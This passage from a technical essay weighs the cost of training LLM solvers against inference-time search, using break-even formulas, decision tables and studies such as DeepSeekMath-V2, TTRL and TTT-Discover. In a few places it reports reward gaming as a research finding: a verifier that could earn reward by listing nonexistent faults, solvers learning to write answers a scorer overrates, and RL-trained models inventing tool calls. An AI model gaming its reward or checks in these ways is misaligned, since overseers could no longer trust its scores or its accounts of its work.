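Training costs range from a few dollars to millions. The fine-tuned model in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) cost about $6, most of it for labeling 2,000 radiology reports with GPT-4o. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) reports costs of $56 and $119 for fine-tuning a 31-billion-parameter model on two kinds of processor.

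Reinforcement learning on large models costs far more. It cost $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on a model with 310 billion parameters and $2.6 million on one with about a trillion. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 per cent during the run and the larger model's from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent. Sampling accounted for 43.8 per cent of the larger model's cost, updating the weights for 43.5 per cent, and grading for 12.7 per cent, or about $330,000.

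Grading costs almost nothing when a script compares numbers, but it can be a large expense when models do the judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training works despite a cheaper verifier's mistakes. However, its experiments did not include training with the most trusted verifier, so they don't show that a cheaper one gives equally good results. Developers can also save on training the verifier. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, offline training came close to the best results at a fifth of the cost of fully online training. But the smallest verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than random choice in some best-of-N tests.

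Training-free methods can also require one-time compute. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) fits a controller that decides how many samples each question needs. Fitting it took about 30 million tokens and saved 2,150 tokens per question compared with the best fixed number of samples, so the savings offset the tokens used for fitting after about 14,000 questions. A developer who expects too few questions to justify training the solver may still find fitting a controller worthwhile.

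### Less visible costs

A verifier that stays in use needs upkeep. If it is a model, the team has to host it, watch its error rates and replace it when the solver changes. Training the solver instead avoids this upkeep, but the team then usually has to host the solver.

Hosting a trained model costs more per problem when it is used less. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* puts the cost of serving the 32-billion-parameter ReTool model at $2 an hour for four processors, which can handle about 400 problems an hour. At that rate, each problem costs $0.005, the figure used in the earlier comparison. At 100 problems an hour, each costs $0.02, the same as with the untrained DeepSeek model and stored lessons, which the team pays for only when using it. Below 100 problems an hour, the trained model costs more per problem, even without counting the cost of training.

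Each new base model requires another training run. The developer can reuse the practice problems, checks and code, but not the old run's changes to the weights. With best-of-N, the developer can use the new model immediately, but should test the verifier again on that model's answers.

### Abilities that training can erode

A solver can get worse at tasks that the reward doesn't measure, as ReTool's model did at web search after training in mathematics. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes text and images as input, only on reasoning rewards. Its performance on a perception task dropped by 7 per cent. Mixing general tasks back into the training, with less weight on those that had stopped improving, prevented the loss. Phan and colleagues point out that a KL penalty isn't guaranteed to prevent such losses, because it measures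 drift only on the current training task.

Imitation seems to harm a model's general abilities more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained models both ways from the same base and data. The models trained by reinforcement learning did well across subjects, while those trained by imitation sometimes lost general abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that both methods caused losses outside mathematics, but reinforcement learning caused smaller ones. Some of the harm from imitation may be temporary. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), most benchmark scores fell early in fine-tuning and recovered with longer training, so a short run can make imitation look worse than it is.

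Solvers can even start to fail on problems from their own training set that they used to solve. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes problems that a solver answered correctly in every sample at one point during RLVR and later got wrong. Rising average accuracy can hide these losses.

Training may also make a solver less likely to say that it can't answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviews experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available, although the training involved no tools. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning makes models abstain less often, but reports conflicting evidence on whether a full training pipeline increases false statements overall. *Breaking the Safety-Capability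 Tradeoff* (2025) found that RLVR improved reasoning without weakening the model's safety guardrails.

The risk is therefore real, but it depends on how the model is trained. Before and after training, a developer should test the abilities that users need, including how the model handles refusals and unanswerable questions, and include these tests in the cost of training.

### The break-even volume

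Let $C$ be the one-time cost of training, $c_{\text{frozen}}$ the cost per query of a training-free method and $c_{\text{trained}}$ the cost per query of the trained solver. After $N$ queries, the training-free method has cost $Nc_{\text{frozen}}$ and the trained solver $C+Nc_{\text{trained}}$. The two are equal at

$$N^*=\frac{C}{c_{\text{frozen}}-c_{\text{trained}}}$$

If the trained solver doesn't cost less per query, training never pays for itself through lower running costs.

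Suppose training costs $50,000 and one answer from the untrained solver costs $0.01. Best-of-16 costs $0.16, ignoring the checks. The trained solver reaches the same accuracy with one answer, but that answer is twice as long and costs $0.02. Training saves $0.14 per query and breaks even after $50{,}000/0.14$, or about 357,000 queries. Small changes to the assumptions can move this a long way:

| Change to the example | One-time cost | Saving per query | Break-even |
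|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0.14 | 357,000 |
| Each check costs $0.005 | $50,000 | $0.22 | 227,000 |
| Sampling stops at the first pass, after five answers on average | $50,000 | $0.03 | 1.7 million |
| Labelled problems cost another $20,000 | $70,000 | $0.14 | 500,000 |
| Two training runs fail before one works | $150,000 | $0.14 | 1.1 million |
| All running costs fall to a fifth | $50,000 | $0.028 | 1.8 million |
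| A newer model cuts only best-of-16's cost to a fifth | $50,000 | $0.012 | 4.2 million |

Training becomes more attractive relative to sampling when each check takes a lot of compute. Sampling uses less compute if it stops as soon as an answer passes the check, so comparing a trained solver with a fixed best-of-16 can make training look better than it should.

If a replacement arrives after 200,000 queries, training has saved $28,000, which leaves the developer with a net loss of $22,000. If the model is useful for six months, training in the original example needs almost 2,000 queries a day to break even.

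Falling prices have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If both running costs in the example fall steadily by a factor of $f$ a year and the system answers $Q$ queries a year, the total saving cannot exceed $0.14Q/\ln f$, however long the system runs. To recover $50,000, the system needs at least 575,000 queries a year if prices fall fivefold and 822,000 if they fall tenfold. The estimate may overstate the fall for a team that keeps the same model, since part of it comes from switching to better ones.

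The formula also assumes that both methods are equally accurate. If the trained solver is one percentage point less accurate and a wrong answer costs $5, the extra mistakes cost $0.05 per query. The saving falls to $0.09 and the break-even point rises to 556,000 queries. With a three-point difference, the extra mistakes cost $0.15 per query, which is more than the $0.14 saved on computation, so training never recovers its cost.

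Experiments can cost much more than the final training run. In the radiology example, the local model cost $0.00016 per report and GPT-4o $0.0024, so the $6 training run would pay for itself after about 2,700 reports. Including the $67 the team spent on its 20 experimental runs raises this to roughly 30,000. Labelling can cost even more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) treats it as the fixed cost of a local model but does not measure that cost, because it depends so much on the subject.

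### Estimating the training bill

A developer can roughly estimate the computation needed before renting any processors. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning, with four for inference and six for the update. Ordinary generation takes about two, so training on one answer takes about as much computation as generating five answers of the same length.

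Suppose a training run has 300 steps, each with 128 problems and eight answers per problem. That makes 307,200 answers, and the run takes about as much computation as generating 1.5 million. If the trained solver's answers are twice as long as the untrained solver's, best-of-16 with the untrained solver uses 14 more answers' worth of computation per query. Training therefore saves as much computation as it used after about 110,000 queries, whatever the size of the model, provided the answers generated during training are no longer than the untrained solver's.

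The break-even point may be lower when measured in money. Sampling accounted for 43.8 per cent of the cost in *MiMo-V2.6*, so the whole run cost about 2.3 times as much as its sampling. At that ratio, the break-even point is about 50,000 queries. Neither estimate includes labels, wages or failed runs.

Choosing practice problems well can considerably reduce the computation needed for training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *sGPO* (2026) first used 1.6 exaFLOPs to sample answers and measure each problem's difficulty, which reduced training from 22.3 to 7.3 exaFLOPs. Removing problems that were too easy or too hard accounted for 69 per cent of the reduction, and adjusting the number of answers per problem accounted for the rest. If the $50,000 in the example were all for computation, the same proportional reduction, including the sampling, would lower it to about $20,000 and the break-even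 point to 143,000 queries.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare different methods on one scale. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model that used Cobbe and colleagues' verifier to choose among 100 solutions outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the verifier used about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each question took 200 times as much inference compute.

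Heavy use can cancel out that saving. Running the small model 200 times takes about seven times as much computation as running the large one once. At 200 tokens per solution, the large model's lower compute per question would offset its extra training compute after roughly 700 million questions. Snell and colleagues reached the same conclusion about heavy use when they compared a small model with one about 14 times larger.

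The compute-equivalent gain gives only a rough sense of a method's value. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, and warn that the gain can change with model size and looks too large on benchmarks where more training hardly helps. Even so, it has become a standard measure of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses it to estimate that early reasoning models improved about as much on three benchmarks as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute.

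In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord separates two parts of that gain. Reinforcement learning makes a solver better at a given answer length, and it also lets the solver make good use of much longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model from which it was probably derived. On the hardest MATH problems, training added about 6 points at equal length, and answers up to 30 times as long added another 28. On GPQA, the two gains were 9 and 15 points.

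Longer answers affect the break-even calculation because the developer pays for them on every query. If the trained solver in the example wrote answers 30 times as long, each would cost $0.30, nearly twice as much as best-of-16. Training might still be worthwhile for the extra accuracy, but it would no longer save money.

Ord also estimates how much accuracy improves with each kind of compute. In OpenAI's published charts, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

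A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. Ord gives an example in which such an increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI objects that these rates come from a few points on charts with little detail, and that better algorithms can change them. It cites a method whose accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold. Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That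 December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Ord's split is useful for estimating running costs, but the 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to use in a budget.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve exactly. A solver learns to predict a number from noisy examples. It then draws $k$ predictions, and a judge selects one by comparing them with its own estimate of the answer. If the judge is perfect and always picks the closest prediction, the average squared error falls in proportion to $1/k^2$ for large $k$, so doubling the samples cuts the error to a quarter. More training examples, by contrast, barely help a solver that already has plenty.

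Drawing more samples loses this advantage as the task gets harder, which the model represents as more noise. If the judge's estimate is far enough off, the error first falls and then rises as $k$ grows. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar optimum when a prompted Mistral-7B judged Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems, but they present this only as qualitative support.

The result compares proportional increases in training data and $k$, not their prices. Doubling the training data is a one-time expense, while doubling $k$ doubles the sampling cost of every query. At $0.01 per sampled answer, going from 16 to 32 samples adds $160,000 over a million queries.

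### A decision table

Limits on weight access and available checks usually rule out several methods before cost matters. The table gives a reasonable starting point for common combinations. "Low volume" means the model will handle fewer queries than the break-even number before it is due for replacement.

| Check on users' problems | Solver's success rate | Volume | Time allowed | Access to weights | Start with |
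|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Low but above zero | Low | Minutes or hours | Not needed | Sampling until an answer passes, up to a budget |
| Informative, such as failed tests | Moderate | Low | Several rounds | Not needed | Revision, with some tests held back |
| Imperfect | Moderate | Low | About one answer | Not needed | Best-of-N or a weighted vote, with N chosen on labelled answers |
| None | Right answer usually the most common | Low | About one answer | Not needed | Majority vote |
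| Any or none, but reliable on practice problems | About 5 to 95% | High | One longer answer | Needed | RLVR or rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
| Any | Practically zero | Any | Any | Needed only for training | A stronger model, or training on its solutions |

Under a strict time limit, sampling answers in parallel can be a better choice than training. If an answer takes ten seconds, 16 parallel answers take as long as the slowest of them, plus the check, while a trained solver that writes twice as much takes about 20 seconds.

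### Three cases

A software company wants to repair faults with a model that it can use only through another company's interface, so it can't train the model. Each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The tests accept every correct repair and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The company should sample or revise until a repair passes. With fresh samples and a limit of five attempts, this costs about $2.10 per fault, and about 87 per cent of accepted repairs are correct. A higher limit wouldn't change that share if all the faults are equally hard. Hidden tests that halve the false acceptance rate would raise it to 93 per cent, so they are a better investment than more attempts.

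A tutoring service answers two million mathematics questions a month with an open-weight model. It has answer keys for practice problems but no way to check answers to students' own questions. Suppose a vote among 16 answers would be as accurate as a solver trained with RLVR. At the prices in the original example, the vote would cost $320,000 a month and the trained solver $40,000, so training would pay for itself in less than a week. The service should choose RLVR if students will wait for the trained solver's longer answers. It should also have teachers read some of the solutions, and test whether the trained solver still explains clearly and recognizes questions that have no answer.

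A research group wants to prove 300 hard theorems in Lean and can wait several days. Each attempt by its solver costs $0.05 and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With a limit of 3,000 attempts per theorem, the solver has a 95 per cent chance of proving each one, at an average cost of $47.50, or about $14,000 for the whole set. Even if every attempt failed, the group would spend $45,000, less than the cost of a $50,000 training run. It should therefore use the solver without further training, unless it expects to prove well over 1,000 similar theorems with the same model.

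## Combining search and training

Developers rarely have to choose between search and training. They can train a solver on answers found by search, train it to work well with a particular search, or train it during the search on the user's own problem. To measure how much search and training each contribute, an experimenter has to test the untrained and trained solvers, each with and without the search, but few studies report all four results.

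### Turning search into training data

The model for much of this work is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and predicts the winner, and a tree search that uses both to examine a position more carefully. They improve each other in a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, choosing every move by tree search.
2. It records how often the search tried each move and who won the game.
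3. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's counts, and its predictions closer to the results.
4. The next games use the improved network.

In the earlier example of tree search, six attempts went through first steps A, B and C two, three and one times. A network trained on those counts would learn to give the steps probabilities of 33, 50 and 17 per cent, so B would start the next search with the highest probability. AlphaZero used 5,000 processors to generate self-play games and 64 to train the network. It also searched during its matches, so its wins don't show how closely the network alone could match the search.

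DeepSeek couldn't make this loop work for text, but best-of-N offers a simpler version that needs no tree or value model. The developer samples N answers to each practice problem, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the solver to write it at the first attempt. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, give the exact target for a pass-or-fail check, which they credit to Sessa and colleagues. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, best-of-N multiplies the probability of every right answer by

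$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

and that of every wrong answer by $(1-p)^{N-1}$. With $p=0.2$ and $N=16$, the factors are 4.9 and 0.035, and a perfect copy would succeed 97 per cent of the time with one answer. The RLVR target has the same form, with different factors. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning differs only in skipping a problem when no sample passes. If the check is a trained scorer, the solver also learns to write the answers that the scorer overrates.

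### Distilling power sampling

Power sampling uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, so it is a natural candidate for distillation. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, start from the formula for the ideal RLVR solver, which gives each answer its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward $r$ is the answer's own log-probability, then

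$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\log\pi_0(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

This is the power distribution with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. Power sampling therefore has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning that rewards the solver's own confidence instead of the verifier's score.

They drew power samples with $\alpha=4$ for 500 MATH training problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate them. On MATH500, they also tried taking four answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token:

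| Solver | Sampling | One answer | Likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Ordinary | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Untrained | Low temperature | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Untrained | Power | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Distilled | Ordinary | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| Distilled | Low temperature | 72.2% | 76.8% |

At a low temperature, the distilled solver matched power sampling without using the extra tokens. If each training problem needed one power sample, the token savings would offset the tokens used to create the training set after about 560 questions, not counting fine-tuning. But the distilled solver scored only 3.9 points higher than an untrained solver at the same temperature, and choosing the most likely of four answers from the untrained solver at that temperature gained more. The comparison separates the contributions of search and training fairly well, although it doesn't include power sampling from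 the distilled solver.

Tomihari and Sato also prove that as $\alpha$ increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and its log-probability, so this kind of sharpening helps when the covariance is positive. In the earlier example with three right answers at 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.4, the covariance is negative, so distillation would train the model to give the wrong answer more often.

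### Training a solver for best-of-N

A solver that gets 16 attempts at each problem needs only one to succeed. Raising its success rate on a problem from 50 to 90 per cent barely changes pass@16, which is already close to 100 per cent, but raising it from 1 to 5 per cent lifts pass@16 from 15 to 56 per cent. Training for pass@1 gives the first improvement ten times the weight of the second. It can also reduce the variety that best-of-N depends on, as the pass@k comparisons showed.

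Chow and colleagues therefore train the solver on the reward of the answer that best-of-N selects. With an exact check, the objective for one problem is $1-(1-p)^N$, and its slope is

$$N(1-p)^{N-1}$$

The slope shows how much a small increase in $p$ is worth. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea to other ways of using the samples. They multiply each ordinary training update by a weight that reflects how much it would improve the final result. For majority vote, they assume that an answer needs a fixed number of votes to win. With 16 samples and a threshold of five votes, their formulas give these weights:

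| Solver's success rate | Reinforcement learning for pass@16 | Imitation for pass@16 | Reinforcement learning for a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | 0.93 | 0.0002 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.67 |

Training for pass@16 concentrates on problems that the solver rarely gets right. Training for a vote mostly ignores these problems, because a right answer with 1 per cent of the votes can't win. It concentrates instead on answers close to the threshold for winning.

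Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for best-of-32 sampling with a learned verifier, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent. Training on the same verifier without accounting for best-of-N did poorly, probably because of reward hacking. When they used an exact reward instead, pass@32 rose from 60.0 to 67.0 per cent. On HumanEval, pass@16 rose from 61.6 to 67.1 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 per cent.

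The best-of-32 gain may have little to do with variety. Training raised the accuracy of a single answer by about as much, from 22 to 26 per cent, so selection added about 4.8 points both before and after training. These figures suggest that the solver simply became better at mathematics. The pass@16 result is stronger evidence for the method, because ordinary training moved coverage in the opposite direction.

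Ousherovitch and Tewari found a clearer trade-off when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH:

| Training objective | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| Pass@4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| Pass@16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Pass@64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

The solver trained for pass@64 gained 7.8 points with 64 attempts but lost 2.3 points with one. A developer who plans to draw four samples would do better with ordinary training. These solvers learned from final answers without worked solutions, so some of the gain at 64 attempts may come from more varied guesses. When solvers did learn from worked solutions, training for a majority vote raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 23.9 to at most 26.2 per cent, a difference close to the standard error of about two points.

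In reinforcement learning, the pass@16 objective raised pass@32 from 35.8 to 40.0 per cent. Both solvers had the same number of attempts in all these comparisons, which separates the effect of the training objective from that of sampling. The method's main technical weakness is that training is unstable for large N, because a few rare successes can dominate an update.

Training for best-of-N can also improve single answers when ordinary training gets stuck at a local optimum. In one of Ousherovitch and Tewari's tests, a model designed proteins for a reward that had a low peak and a higher peak, separated by a penalized region. Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the low peak and averaged 3.2 points per design, while training for best-of-8 reached the higher peak and averaged 9.8. In a second protein task, the same objective lowered the single-sample average from 7.3 to 5.7 but raised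 the expected best score among 32 samples from 8.9 to 9.9.

### A prover that checks its own proofs

Both methods use a separate verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model both to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to find faults in them. The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier lists a proof's faults and predicts its score, and its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the experts' score.

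The verifier can earn this reward by correctly predicting a low score even if the faults it lists do not exist. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed faults are real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

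The prover then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The prover's reward has two terms. The first is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high if the prover predicts that score and describes the proof's faults accurately. A prover that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect receives 0, while one that describes the faults accurately receives up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The prover therefore gets a higher reward if it finds and repairs its mistakes before it finishes.

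As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team labelled each new proof by running the verifier on it many times, using the meta-verifier to check any reported faults, and assigning the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

For the hardest problems, the trained model also runs a large search:

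1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found faults.
3. It writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs and adds it to the pool.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, the search can produce about 8,000 proofs and half a million reports for one problem. With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. Experts graded the model's proofs.

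These scores don't show how much the training contributed, because the team didn't run a model without that training through the same search. Huang and Yang's pipeline also solved five of the six IMO problems, without training any models for it. Without any search, DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but the scores came from its own verifier, which it had been trained to satisfy. The evidence that revision helps also relies on that verifier's scores.

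### Learning from votes on the test questions

Training can also happen after the questions arrive. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply reinforcement learning to unlabelled test questions, with a majority vote in place of the known answers:

1. The solver writes 64 answers to each question.
2. A script takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Answers that match the label earn 1, and the others earn 0.
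4. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the answers, and the updated solver starts again.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on each benchmark as a whole rather than on one question at a time. Its pass@1 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on GPQA.

In a further comparison, the trained solver's single answers were more accurate on every benchmark than a 64-sample vote from the starting solver, so the method does more than teach the solver to repeat its first vote. Better answers produced better votes, which supplied better labels. Training used far more samples than the vote did, but a larger vote probably wouldn't have matched the trained solver, since voting accuracy on mathematics levels off at around 64 samples. The comparison therefore separates the effect of training from that of voting reasonably well.

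Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the token limit. On the easiest MATH500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver initially averaged 2,339 tokens per answer, with a limit of 3,072, and was right 25.9 per cent of the time. After training, it averaged 624 tokens and was right 71.2 per cent of the time.

Zuo and colleagues explain why training can work despite many wrong labels. At the start of the AIME run, only 37 per cent of the labels were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because a wrong answer correctly earns 0 if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong. But when a label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward for that question is wrong too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then gains votes with each round, and uses tools to check answers and correct the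 vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong majority vote. The answer the solver gives most often overall may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance in a small sample. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case.

### Learning from variants of one theorem

When a solver is working on a single hard theorem, Lean can judge each proof exactly, but the solver learns nothing if every attempt fails. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero that addresses this problem by practising on related theorems. If the target is an inequality for any number of variables, for example, a useful variant might be the case with three variables.

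AlphaProof first trains on millions of problems that a program has translated into Lean. For the most difficult targets, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes generating millions of variants of each target at inference time and training on them. Some variants are easy enough to prove, so the system can learn from successful proofs before it can prove the target. This training specializes the solver in the target and similar problems.

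AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind (2024). They took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants have nine hours for all six. AlphaProof combined earlier training, tree search and training on variants of the contest problems, so this result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

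### Training while searching for one solution

TTT-Discover trains directly on the target problem, which works if the evaluator gives graded scores. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used it to look for record-breaking programs and mathematical constructions. Like AlphaEvolve, it keeps a pool of earlier solutions, but it also updates the solver's weights. Each of its 50 steps works as follows:

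1. The search picks earlier solutions to build on. It favours those that have led to the best results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. The solver writes 512 new attempts.
3. The evaluator scores them and the system adds them to the pool.
4. A training update raises the probability of the best attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but here only the best one matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward $R_i$ the advantage

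$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}_j\,e^{\beta R_j}}-1$$

apart from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Here a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best attempts. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta=2$, their advantages are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Subtracting the mean would give −1, 0 and +1, so this formula discourages the middling attempt as well as the worst one. The system adjusts $\beta$ during the run, because a fixed value that suits the start is too weak to reward the small improvements near the end.

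The team tested search and training separately on a competition to write a fast program for graphics processors. These are the running times of the best programs, in microseconds:

| Solver's weights | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated during the run | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone barely sped up the program, while search alone made it 2.6 times as fast. Adding training to the search made it another 1.7 times as fast, enough to beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. This gain depended on the training objective, since training for the average reward improved the search result only from 2,061 to 1,986 microseconds. All versions used the same number of attempts, so this comparison separates the effects of search and training more cleanly than the other studies here, though it covers a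 single task and apparently one run of each version.

On other tasks, training mattered less. For Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a number theory question where smaller values are better, AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924 and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. But 25,600 independent samples from the same model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 0.380906 with frozen weights. On a cell biology task, an open version of AlphaEvolve scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, and TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73. TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve on one inequality or the best human in a second programming competition.

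### Inference without frozen weights

Ke and colleagues' division between learning to reason and inference scaling holds only if the solver stays frozen while it answers. TTT-Discover belongs to both regimes because it updates the solver's weights 50 times while producing one answer. Niu and colleagues' scheme accommodates this case by allowing a system to update its state and use extra computation at the same time. Power self-distillation falls outside that scheme because it trains offline, although its training data come from an inference method.

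| Method | Training before use | Weights change while answering | Extra sampling or search while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | None added | No | Yes |
| Power self-distillation | Yes | No | No |
| Training for best-of-N | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| TTRL | None added | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TTT-Discover | None added | Yes | Yes |

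*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model during the search to propose high-level changes, while a much larger frozen model writes the solutions. The phrase "the solver's weights" is ambiguous here because the system learns from the problem, but the model that produces the final answer doesn't change.

When a developer trains a model on a single problem, they can't spread the cost over many queries. A TTT-Discover run costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt, and each new problem requires a new run from the original model. A hundred problems would therefore cost about $50,000, as much as the training run in the earlier break-even example.
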